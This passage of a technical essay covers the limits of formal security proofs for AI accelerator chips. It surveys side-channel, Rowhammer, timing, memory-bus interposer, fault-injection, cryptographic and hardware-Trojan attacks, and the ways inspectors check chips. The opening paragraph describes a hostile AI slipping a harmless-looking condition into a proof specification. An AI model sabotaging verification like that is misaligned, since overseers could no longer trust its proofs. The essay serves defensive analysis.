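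This affects Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that chips should run only proven programs, because AI may also help write the rules. A hostile AI wouldn't need to fool the proof checker if it could get people to accept a rule with an extra condition that looks harmless, like the "P is 0" above. The agent that writes the proof should therefore not be able to change the specification, the assumptions or the model of the chip, and a person or an independent agent should review every change to them.

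Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but DeepMind's researchers report the same about Signal, where most of their effort went into specifications. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine model that people have to trust. Reading them once at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours, which is feasible for an important product but easy to do badly.

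An accelerator maker would have a harder time getting started. Signal has published detailed descriptions of its protocol, and researchers had already formalised parts of it, whereas Sorensen and Khlaaf looked for a unified security specification for GPUs and didn't find one. Agents may soon be able to prove that a GPU keeps its users' data separate, but someone first has to write down everything that separation requires.

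## Which attacks can succeed against a chip with a correct proof?

A correct proof rules out every attack that violates its specification and stays within its model of the chip and its threat model. To succeed anyway, an attacker has to exploit something the model leaves out or do something the threat model excludes. The chips in the following cases had no published security proofs, but a correct proof about the RTL would not have prevented most of the attacks.

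| Assumption | What contradicts it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers see only the listed outputs | A chip's radiation reveals the structure of its model | A probe close to the chip |
| Memory keeps what was written | Bits flip in GPU memory | Permission to run programs on the GPU |
| Instructions take the time that the model gives | A matrix unit takes time to wake up | A program on the same processor core |
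| Nobody taps the memory bus | Devices between processor and memory expose attestation keys | Access to the server's circuit board |
| Logic gates work correctly | A drop in voltage disturbs a security check | Access to the server's circuit board |
| Nobody can break the cryptography | AI companies have found new mathematical weaknesses | A method and enough computing power |

### Radiation that reveals a model's structure

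The currents in a chip create a weak electromagnetic field that changes with what the chip is doing. The RTL doesn't describe this field, so a proof about the RTL can't account for an attacker who measures it.

*TPUXtract* describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside data centres. The researchers used the chip's radiation to recover the type and size of each layer in a neural network, along with settings such as the activation function, but not the network's weights. They tested the method on well-known image-recognition networks, including ResNet-50 and Inception V3. NC State reports 99.91 per cent accuracy and says the attack also works on models the attacker has never seen. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues use the same chip's radiation to recover the user's input, which on such devices may be a medical image or a fingerprint.

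Masking would help against the second attack more than the first. It hides the numbers in a calculation, but a layer with 1,000 nodes still needs more multiplications than one with 100. To hide the model's structure too, the chip would have to perform the same sequence of operations for every model. Engineers could check this at the RTL with a two-copy proof that assumes the attacker can see each circuit's activity at each tick.

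Such a chip would waste a lot of work. A network with 1,000 inputs and three layers of 1,000, 200 and 50 nodes, where every node uses all the outputs of the layer before, needs 1,210,000 multiplications. If the chip treats every layer as if it had 1,000 nodes, it needs 3,000,000, about two and a half times as many. Masking would multiply the work again, and the tools for verifying masking already fail on very small multipliers. Full protection against radiation can therefore be specified, but it is currently far from achievable for a large accelerator.

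### Bits that flip without a write

Proofs about memory isolation normally assume that a stored bit keeps its value until something writes to it. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges, arranged in rows. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program that opens one row very often can make charge leak from the neighbouring rows, and bits there can flip before the memory next refreshes them.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on an NVIDIA GPU, an A6000 workstation card. The attack caused only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte, but this was enough to damage a model's weights and make its answers less accurate. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a much stronger version, which caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of workstation GPU.

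NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer is to turn on error correction. The GPU then stores extra bits with the data, which let it correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Three wrong bits can defeat it. A simple code that stores every bit four times has the same limits:

| Stored bits, originally 0000 | What the memory does |
|---|---|
| 0001 | Corrects them to 0000 |
| 0011 | Reports an error, because the vote is tied |
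| 0111 | "Corrects" them to 1111, without a warning |

In the memory they tested, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two bit flips and two blocks with three. With error correction on, they still took full control of the computer that hosted an A6000. Even the errors that the GPU detected helped them, because it took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which could use the wrong data in the meantime. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could crash this GPU about once an hour.

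Lin and colleagues tried the attack on some GPUs with HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre accelerators, and it caused no bit flips. This result doesn't show whether those accelerators are vulnerable.

Bit flips are a concern for a proof when they occur in the tables that record which program may use which memory. Even if a theorem correctly establishes that no tenant can write to these tables, a tenant could still flip bits in them by opening the memory rows next to them.

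A richer model could cover this attack at a moderate cost. Let *n*ᵣ be the number of times that the neighbours of row *r* have been opened since its last refresh, and suppose that measurements show no flips in a row until this number reaches *H*. The model can then allow any bit in row *r* to flip once *n*ᵣ ≥ *H*. Engineers have to prove that the memory's control circuits always refresh the row in time:

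*n*ᵣ < *H* for every row *r* at every tick

This is an ordinary invariant about counters, and the solver needs no model of electric charge. Lin and colleagues recommend hardware that counts how often each row is opened, though its overhead on GPUs is still unexplored. For comparison, the existing error correction uses 6.25 per cent of the memory and slows the GPU by up to 10 per cent.

The difficult part is choosing *H*, because it comes from measurements on a sample of memory chips, and other chips may be weaker than any in the sample. A low value gives a safety margin but requires more refreshes. If rows further away also cause flips, the model has to count those too.

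### A power-saving feature with its own timing

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied AMX, Intel's matrix unit. AMX powers down in stages when it is idle, and waking it can delay the next matrix instruction by as much as 20,000 clock cycles. Intel had not documented this feature. A program on the same processor core can learn how recently another program used AMX by timing its own matrix instructions.

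This can reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and networks with exit branches stop early when they are confident. An early stop leaves AMX idle for longer, so the attacker's next instruction takes more time. For a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the attack was right 81 per cent of the time. Hiding the model's confidence scores doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't need them.

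This leak is much easier to include in a proof than radiation, because counters and clock ticks determine wake-up delays. For example, suppose a matrix unit goes to sleep after 1,000 idle ticks and needs 500 to wake up. In one copy of the system, tenant A's last multiplication comes 10 ticks before the change of owner, so the unit is still awake and tenant B's first multiplication starts at once. In the other copy, A's last multiplication comes 5,000 ticks before the change, so the unit is asleep and B's first multiplication starts 500 ticks late. This difference makes the two-copy proof fail.

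The remedy, similar to clearing the scratchpad, is to put the unit in the same power state every time it changes owner. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that turning AMX off at each switch between programs increases power consumption by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on how often switches occur.

The proof has to include the power controller. Engineers usually describe power switching in a separate file from the RTL, so a tool that reads only the RTL would check the unit as if it were always powered on. Outsiders are worse off, since they can't model a feature they don't know exists.

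Other timing leaks depend on how much power the chip uses. Kalyanapu and colleagues mention Hertzbleed, an attack that exploits processors that lower their clock speed when they use too much power. Power use depends on the data, so a calculation can take a fixed number of clock ticks but a variable amount of time. A million ticks take 333 microseconds at 3 billion ticks per second and 345 microseconds at 2.9 billion. The RTL represents time only in ticks, so a proof about the RTL would miss this difference. A fixed clock speed would remove it, but the speed would have to be low enough to keep the most demanding workload within the power limit.

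### Attackers on the memory bus

In 2025, three attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail targeted a part of the system that chip makers had explicitly left unprotected against physical access. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules.

Intel describes WireTap as a passive attack, meaning that it only observed encrypted data travelling to and from memory. Battering RAM also redirected memory accesses, which let the attackers read and change protected data. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, reports that the device cost less than 50 euros. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the passive attack to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. They spent less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

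The passive attacks work without breaking the encryption, because the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An attacker who knows that a stored value was "yes" at one moment, and later sees the same encrypted form at that address, knows that the value is "yes" again. Chuang and colleagues used such comparisons to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel processor. They could then sign false reports about software that had no protection.

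NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, so the forged CPU reports undermined it too. The researchers took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in one computer and presented it as if it came from another. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, and lists the H100 and B100 among the GPUs that offer confidential computing. A customer could therefore receive a valid report from a GPU that never handles the customer's data, and the data would be exposed even if every theorem about that GPU were true.

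Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues object that many people use these chips because they don't want to trust the operator. In a large cloud company's data centre, guards and locked doors offer some protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says that nothing else keeps an attacker's equipment from the keys, and that the attack takes 15 minutes. Guards don't help if they work for the attacker, as they do when a state wants to verify what a rival does in the rival's own data centre.

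A richer threat model would let the attacker see every signal on the bus. The two-copy proof would then fail, even if nobody can decrypt anything:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First value at an address | 5 | 5 |
| Second value at the same address | 5 | 7 |
| Encrypted forms on the bus | X, X | X, Y |

The attacker can tell the copies apart because the encrypted form repeats in only one of them. If the chip mixes into the encryption a counter that increases with every write, the repetition disappears and the proof can succeed. To stop an active device like the one in Battering RAM, the chip also needs to check that each value is authentic and the latest one for its address.

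The main expense is hardware. If every 64-byte block has an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value, a terabyte of memory needs another 250 gigabytes to store them, although designs in which blocks share counters need less. Intel's earlier technology for PCs had stronger protection, but for at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this stronger protection so that servers could protect a terabyte, and can't restore it by updating existing processors.

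Accelerators with HBM are less exposed to interposer attacks because the memory is inside the same package as the chip, with no socket for an interposer. A proof could also address the borrowed GPU report. The specification would have to require that the GPU that signed the report also holds the encryption keys for the customer's session, and that those keys connect it to the customer's own virtual machine. Protocol provers can check such requirements, but the second still depends on the CPU's attestation key being safe.

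### Faults caused by voltage or light

Logic gates give correct results only if they have enough voltage and enough time. When the voltage drops for a moment, signals arrive late and a register may store the wrong value. A laser pulse can disturb a transistor directly. A well-timed fault can make a chip skip a security check or accept the wrong result.

In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used a brief drop in voltage to make the security processor in AMD's server chips run firmware that AMD had not signed. They could also extract the chips' attestation keys. A proof that the boot code checks signatures correctly would not have ruled out this attack, because such a proof assumes that the processor executes the code correctly.

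Engineers can include faults in the model by letting the attacker flip stored bits. The repaired toy chip has ten: eight in the scratchpad word S, the owner O and the bit P, which is 1 while ownership is changing. If the attacker may flip one of them once, the solver finds two ways to leak A's secret:

- O flips from A to B during A's turn, and B reads S.
- P flips from 0 to 1 during A's turn. At the next tick, the chip hands S to B without having cleared it.

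Flips in S can damage data, but they don't reveal A's secret to B, so the engineers need to protect only O and P. They can store each three times and use the majority value, which increases the chip's storage from 10 bits to 14. The proof then succeeds if at most one bit can flip. It still fails if two can, because flipping two copies of O changes the majority value.

The limit on the number of flips is therefore part of the theorem. Without a limit, the attacker could set O to B, so no design would be secure. A limit of one flip may be reasonable for a laser aimed at a single spot, but it is much harder to justify for a drop in voltage, which can disturb all three copies at once. The circuits that take the majority vote can fail too, so a realistic model has to allow faults in gates as well as in stored bits.

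Proofs also become harder as the limit on faults rises. A processor with 10,000 stored bits that runs for 1,000 ticks has 10 million possible single bit flips and about 50 trillion possible pairs. A solver's formula has to allow for all of them, though the solver doesn't have to try each one separately. This approach looks feasible for the few bits that control a small root of trust. For a whole accelerator, the extra circuits alone would probably be too expensive, and experiments would still have to show how many faults an attacker can cause.

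### Cryptography that turns out to be weak

Most proofs about secure boot and attestation assume that nobody can forge a signature. The proofs about Signal and about WADJET's gate also assume that the underlying cryptography is secure.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. Better software can't remove such weaknesses. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. They have not named the affected algorithms, so the public doesn't know whether these include the signature algorithms that AI accelerators use.

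If an attacker can compute a private key from the matching public key, the consequences depend on whose key it is.

| Compromised key | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Sign false reports in that chip's name |
| The maker's firmware key | Sign firmware that every chip of that type accepts |
| The maker's root certificate key | Create certificates for chips that don't exist |

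The theorem "this key never leaves the chip" remains true in the first case, but it no longer matters because the attacker can work out the key without touching the chip.

This problem is worse in hardware because some hardware can't be updated. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency wants owners to plan to replace hardware where necessary. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) proposed the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for devices whose trusted keys are set at the factory and can't be changed in the field.

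The secret in a chip's fuses can usually stay the same when the signature algorithm is replaced, because it is a random number from which new firmware could derive a key for a different algorithm. But someone has to confirm that the new key belongs to the chip. If the evidence is a signature the chip made with the old algorithm, anyone who can forge such signatures can pass off their own key as the chip's. The maker therefore has to certify the new keys before forgery becomes practical, or rely on factory records that don't depend on the old algorithm. Boot code that can't be changed is harder to deal with, because it will go on accepting signatures made with the old algorithm for as long as the chip is in use.

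A new algorithm may also turn out to be weaker than expected. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, one of which is for signatures. This attack is unrelated to the weaknesses announced in December. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel's advice includes combining schemes based on different mathematics.

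For secure boot, this means running firmware only if it has two valid signatures, one from each scheme, so a forger has to break both schemes. This rule is easy to state, and it is fairly easy to prove that boot code follows it. It requires a second verification program or circuit and more space for keys and signatures.

Modeling the chip in more detail would not prove that its cryptography is secure. A security proof for a signature scheme typically shows that anyone who can forge signatures can also solve some mathematical problem. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and doing so in the usual sense would also prove that P is not equal to NP, a major open question in computer science.

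Some simpler schemes have complete proofs. Suppose a chip and a customer share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, both smaller than a large prime *p*. To authenticate a message *m*, the chip sends the tag

*t* = *am* + *b* (mod *p*)

Someone who has seen one message and its tag can guess the right tag for a different message with probability only 1/*p*, however much computing power they have. But each message needs a fresh *b*, and the customer must share the secrets with the chip in advance. The customer could also forge the chip's reports, so the reports would not convince anyone else. Public attestation needs signatures that anyone can check but only the chip can make, and the security of such signatures always depends on some unproved assumption.

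### Dickson and Omohundro on physical guarantees

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs can't provide the strong guarantees about the physical world that Tegmark, Omohundro and the supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI hope for. Its main reason is that a proof is about symbols. Engineers who build bridges, drones and cars also use mathematical models, but they get estimates of how often something fails, not guarantees that it won't.

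Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not show that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer had no defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

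He makes four further objections. The most serious AI threats involve people and other living things, which are too complex to model. Nobody can measure the state of the world precisely enough to start such a model. AI will not help much with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Someone who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

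Omohundro replied that he agrees with most of these points but draws different conclusions. He wants engineers to design systems whose safety can be verified, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones, and he expects AI to make this much cheaper. He also thinks physics is understood well enough. The known laws have passed every test at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. To exploit unknown physics, an attacker would need equipment like a giant particle accelerator.

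Nor does a proof about a physical system have to simulate it in detail. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes. The weight can therefore never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting position, no matter how long it moves. For Rowhammer, he suggests a formal model that includes the electrical and material physics of the memory chip. It could identify every dangerous pattern of memory accesses, and software could then be translated into equivalent programs that avoid them.

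Like the spring's bound, the limit on *n*ᵣ for Rowhammer replaces a detailed simulation with a simple bound. But the spring's bound holds only if nobody pushes the weight, and a laser or a sudden drop in voltage disturbs a chip in the same way. An engineer also can't work out from the fundamental laws how often a program can open a row in a particular memory chip before the data in neighbouring rows changes. That number depends on tiny differences in manufacture, so somebody has to measure it.

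The claim that tamper sensors protect a chip's keys also has a digital part and a physical part. Current tools could prove the digital part, which is that if the alarm signal is 1, every key register is 0 within, say, ten ticks, whatever else the chip is doing. The physical part is that every possible intrusion triggers the alarm while the circuit still has power. This depends on drills, chemicals, temperatures and materials, and the evidence for it will mostly come from people who try to get in. The same is true of the secure enclosure in flexHEG.

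Several of Dickson's objections are much weaker for chips than for the systems that worry him most. A proof that tenant B can't read tenant A's data doesn't require a model of the human body. The starting state isn't a problem either, because a reset sets the important registers and an inductive proof can allow every possible value in the rest. One reader complained that Dickson's essay attacks broader claims than the proposals make. Their examples include hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time, a narrower goal than preventing all harm.

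Part of Dickson's forecast about AI also now looks wrong. AI agents now write proofs millions of lines long, and in the Signal project they also wrote the formal model of the Arm processor. But the researchers spent most of their effort on the specifications, which fits his view that modelling and specification are harder than proving. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by another sceptic, likewise welcomes AI-built verified software and tools but rejects them as a substitute for work on AI safety.

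Dickson's objection about symbols still applies, but more strongly to some attacks than others. Engineers could add wake-up delays to a model now, and could add Rowhammer and the memory bus with better hardware. Modeling faults requires a limit that only experiments can justify. Current tools can't model the radiation from a full accelerator, and any model must include the assumption that the cryptography is hard to break.

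The arithmetic of the Mars missions doesn't carry over to security, because attackers look for whatever weakness is left, whereas mechanical failures don't become more common when software improves. This could make a proof nearly worthless if the remaining attacks are just as easy, but it could also make the proof more valuable than the share of known flaws it rules out would suggest. Anyone who rents a GPU can try to exploit a flaw in its memory isolation from another continent, while an attacker with an interposer or a laser has to get into the building. For a lab that wants to protect its weights from thieves, proofs against remote attacks and guards against physical ones complement each other. For two states that don't trust each other, physical attacks are the main problem, and Dickson's scepticism is justified.

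A proof about a chip's design can't show a buyer whether the factory built that design. The chip has billions of transistors, which nobody can see without special equipment.

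## How can anyone tell that a manufactured chip is the proven design?

The proof applies to a design file, and other people make the chip from that file. To rely on the proof, a buyer needs evidence that every step between the file and the chip preserved the design. Software can check the steps that convert one file into another. From the factory onwards, someone has to inspect physical objects, and inspection can show only that the chip probably matches the design.

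| Step | What could go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought blocks join the design | A supplier has hidden a malicious function | Proof, if the buyer gets the source code |
| RTL becomes a netlist | A design tool adds or changes gates | Equivalence checking |
| Netlist becomes a layout | Someone edits the layout | Software extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist |
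| The layout goes to the factory | Someone replaces the file on the way | A digital signature on the file |
| The factory makes masks (the stencils for printing each layer) and then chips | An insider changes the masks or the materials | Microscopes and electrical tests |
| Packaging and delivery | Someone swaps the chip | Identity checks and inspection on arrival |

If an independent checker compares a design tool's output with its input, the buyer has to trust the checker instead of the tool. The buyer could use two checkers from rival companies, so that a malicious change would have to get past both. Baker and colleagues mention another option, running the design tools again and comparing the results. But the tools don't always produce the same output twice, and running them on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

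### Trojans in the source code and in the factory

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger, which keeps it inactive during tests, and a payload, which does the damage. Suppose a supplier sells a version of the repaired toy chip with a hidden extra bit. If tenant A writes four particular values in a row, the bit becomes 1, and the chip stops clearing S when the owner changes. Four random writes would have a one in 256^4 chance of setting the bit, or about one in 4.3 billion. A bounded search would find the leak within eight steps, because the solver can set the written values.

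If the factory makes the same change, the proof still succeeds, because the RTL hasn't changed. The factory can also make changes that aren't possible in the RTL, such as altering the silicon's doping (the traces of other elements that control how it conducts) so that a transistor's input is stuck at 0 or 1. This adds no gates or wires, but it is hard to build a sophisticated trigger this way, so ordinary tests are more likely to expose the change.

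Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, combined a rare trigger with a very small circuit. They attached a capacitor, which stores electric charge, to a wire in a processor that rarely switches in normal programs. Each time the wire switches, a smaller capacitor passes some charge to the main one and raises its voltage *V* by

Δ*V* = (*V*ₛ − *V*) × *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

Here *V*ₛ is the supply voltage, *C*₁ the size of the small capacitor and *C*₂ the size of the main one. If *C*₂ is nine times *C*₁, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the main capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage. After seven switches, the main capacitor's voltage is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52 per cent, of the supply. If the threshold is half the supply voltage, the seventh switch activates the payload, which sets the processor's privilege bit and gives the attacker's program full control. If the wire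 stops switching, the charge leaks away within microseconds.

A digital model can't represent this Trojan, because a bit in the model is either 0 or 1 and can't be partly charged. Yang and colleagues had the processor manufactured, and the attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. None of the five ordinary programs they ran set it off. Measuring power use wouldn't help much to detect the Trojan, because its trigger circuit needs at most half a microwatt, while the processor used between 16 and 24 milliwatts when running programs.

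Designers can try to leave attackers no room in a chip's layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Another defence is to add circuits to the chip that check its behaviour while it runs. *R2D2* (2018) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when important signals switch abnormally often, and reports testing it on a manufactured processor with an analogue Trojan. *SCARF* (2024) turns assertions from the verification stage into checking circuits on the chip. The scratchpad's rule that every word is 0 when a new owner takes over could become such a circuit. These checkers make an attack harder, but a factory that recognises them in the layout could also disable them.

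### Comparing chips with their layouts

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether electron microscopes can find changes in real chips. They used four chips from successive generations, with 3.4 million cells in total. A cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate, from the factory's library. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, the researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so one of them changed the design files instead. The others then had to find ten differences per chip without knowing where to look. Each chip had four cells that were missing from its design file and six that differed from the cells in the file.

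Researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and compared every cell with the layout. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method for the replaced cells.

| Generation | Added cells found (2023) | Replaced cells found (2023) | False alarms for replaced cells (2023) | Replaced cells found (2026) | False alarms for replaced cells (2026) |
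|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 study detected 37 of 40 changes, and all three it missed were on the chip with the smallest transistors. It raised a few hundred false alarms among more than a million cells, few enough for a person to check each one. It found every added cell, which is encouraging for defence against Trojans like A2, because A2 also needs an extra cell. But the images show only the lowest layer, so they wouldn't reveal a change to the wiring above it.

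The method that scored perfectly in 2026 can still miss a deliberate swap of one cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical metal contacts that show up as bright dots. They found pairs of cells with different functions but identical dots: five pairs in the 28-nanometre library and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. One cell in such a pair might pass a signal on unchanged while the other inverts it. The replacements in the original test were random, and evidently none of them used an identical pair. A knowledgeable attacker would choose one deliberately, and sharper images of the same kind wouldn't reveal the swap.

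Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated the danger by putting a backdoor into a layout of Ibex, the processor core with the open correctness proof, but they didn't manufacture the chip. In the 28-nanometre version, replacing two cells made the core treat every program as fully privileged. If the chip were made, every theorem about Ibex's source code would still be true, and the microscope images would match the layout. This backdoor has no trigger, so a simple test in which an unprivileged program requests protected data would expose it. Adding a trigger would require replacing many more cells.

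The remedy is to tell the design tools not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues did this, the area grew by only 0.013 per cent and power use by 0.022 per cent. The factory could still insert one of these cells, but it would look different from the cell that belongs there.

They expect the problem to get worse as transistors shrink. Their evidence covers only four libraries, all with much larger transistors than those in current AI accelerators. There seems to be no comparable public test for current accelerators.

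### How many chips must inspectors destroy?

This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a large batch has been altered and they examine *n* chips at random, the chance that they see no altered chip is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

For *f* = 1 per cent, this falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299.

| Share of chips altered | Sample for a 95 per cent chance of including one |
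|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

A change to the masks normally affects every chip made with them, so examining a single chip can be enough to detect it. To alter only some chips, the factory has to use a second set of masks or swap chips later. One expert Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a mask change, because it needs several approvals. A government could order them to keep quiet, but any of them could still become a whistleblower.

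Sampling is much better at catching attackers who must alter many chips than those who need to alter only a few. A state that wants to hide a large training run needs thousands of altered chips. If it alters 10,000 out of 100,000, a random sample of 29 will probably include at least one. A thief who wants a model's weights may need only one altered chip in the right server. A random sample of 300 from the same 100,000 would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including that chip.

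These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only a fraction *d* of them, the formula becomes (1 − *fd*)^*n*. With *d* = 50 per cent and *f* = 1 per cent, they need about 600 chips. If the attacker has used only cells that look identical to the originals, *d* is zero and no sample is large enough. The inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves, after the factory has finished the whole batch.

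Imaging a chip is also slow. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph the lowest layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator chip, and smaller transistors need finer images. Baker and colleagues note that chips can have up to 100 layers. They suggest working in parallel, for example by grinding each of several identical chips down to a different layer, though this requires more equipment and destroys more chips.

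Scanning only the critical block is more realistic. If a root of trust covers one square millimetre, ten microscopes could photograph the lowest layer of 300 samples in about seven weeks. But the inspectors also have to confirm that this block controls the rest of the chip. The factory could build a perfect root of trust as a decoy, or leave the block unchanged and add a path from the accelerator's memory to the outside. This is an argument for separate guarantee devices, which can be small enough for inspectors to scan completely.

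### Looking through the back of a chip

A destructive test gives no direct evidence about the chip that the buyer will use, because it destroys the chips it examines. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes a way to look inside a chip without damaging it, even when it is already soldered to a circuit board. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1,000 nanometres, which an ordinary digital camera can record once its infrared filter is removed. The light enters through the back of the chip, reflects off the lowest metal layer and returns to the camera.

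Each pixel in Huang's images covers between one and two micrometres, while a logic gate in a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The images therefore can't show individual gates, and they can't show changes in doping at all. They show the number and position of large blocks, and the size of a memory to within a few rows. A buyer could use them to detect a counterfeit or an extra processor. A2's trigger circuit measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, so it would cover about four pixels.

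Huang suggests combining the images with self-tests. The chip would compute a checksum that depends on many of its stored bits. A Trojan that interferes with the computation would need extra circuits to fake the right answer, and these would eventually be large enough to see. This works against Trojans that would change the checksum during the test, but A2 changes nothing until its trigger fires, so it wouldn't need extra circuits to pass.

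The method requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, and on an accelerator someone would first have to remove the cooler. It also works best with an open design, because otherwise only the company knows what the picture should look like.

### Fingerprints, larger transistors and rival suppliers

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny, accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint. Many PUFs use memory cells, each of which tends to start up as 0 or as 1 because of these differences. Suppose a chip has 256 such cells. About 128 of them would start up with different values on another chip. Between two readings of the same chip, a dozen might differ, which error correction can repair. The chip can then derive a secret key from the pattern whenever it needs one, without storing the key.

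If the factory records a public key that matches this secret, the buyer can check that the chip they receive is the one that left the factory. This doesn't show that the circuit matches the proven design, because a chip that left the factory with a Trojan would pass the same check. A dishonest factory could also build a circuit that imitates a PUF but computes its answers from a number the factory knows.

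Petrie and Aarne would also use PUFs to protect an enclosure. The key would come from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's walls, so breaking in would destroy the key. But deriving a key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and an attacker might read the key from the chip's registers while it is in use. For devices that rival states share, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that watches the manufacturing publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that anyone can compare the tables.

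Larger transistors make a critical block easier to inspect, and more countries can make them, but they also make the block larger and slower. Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre chip has about seven times as many cells per square millimetre as their 90-nanometre chip. The extra size and lower speed are acceptable for a root of trust or a guarantee processor, but not for a whole accelerator. Designers using the 90-nanometre library would still have to avoid its pair of identical cells.

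An open design helps inspectors, but Yang and colleagues note that a public specification also makes it easier for an attacker in the factory to find the wires to tamper with. One response is to use a reprogrammable chip, because the factory then can't know which part of it will hold the privilege bit. Petrie and Aarne add that the owner can switch between configurations that do the same job.

Buying the same device from rival suppliers protects against a Trojan in one supplier's device, but the right way to combine the devices depends on what the buyer wants to protect. The majority vote among three guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne suggest doesn't protect a secret that all three can read, because any one of them could leak it. To protect a key, the buyer can split it into three random shares, as in masking, and give one to each device. The devices then have to sign messages together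 without ever combining the shares. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) uses a similar idea to build high-assurance cryptographic hardware from untrusted components.

| Measure | For a buyer who trusts the factory | For a state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| PUF | Detects a swap during delivery | Tracks devices whose manufacture it has watched |
| Destructive imaging | Rarely worth the cost | Detects large-scale tampering, apart from cells that look identical |
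| Infrared inspection | Detects counterfeits | Rules out large additions to the chips in use |
| Open design | Lets outsiders look for mistakes | Provides the reference for every image |
| Larger transistors | Little benefit | Clearer images, and perhaps production at home |
| Rival suppliers | Protects against one supplier's mistakes | Protects against Trojans unless the suppliers cooperate |

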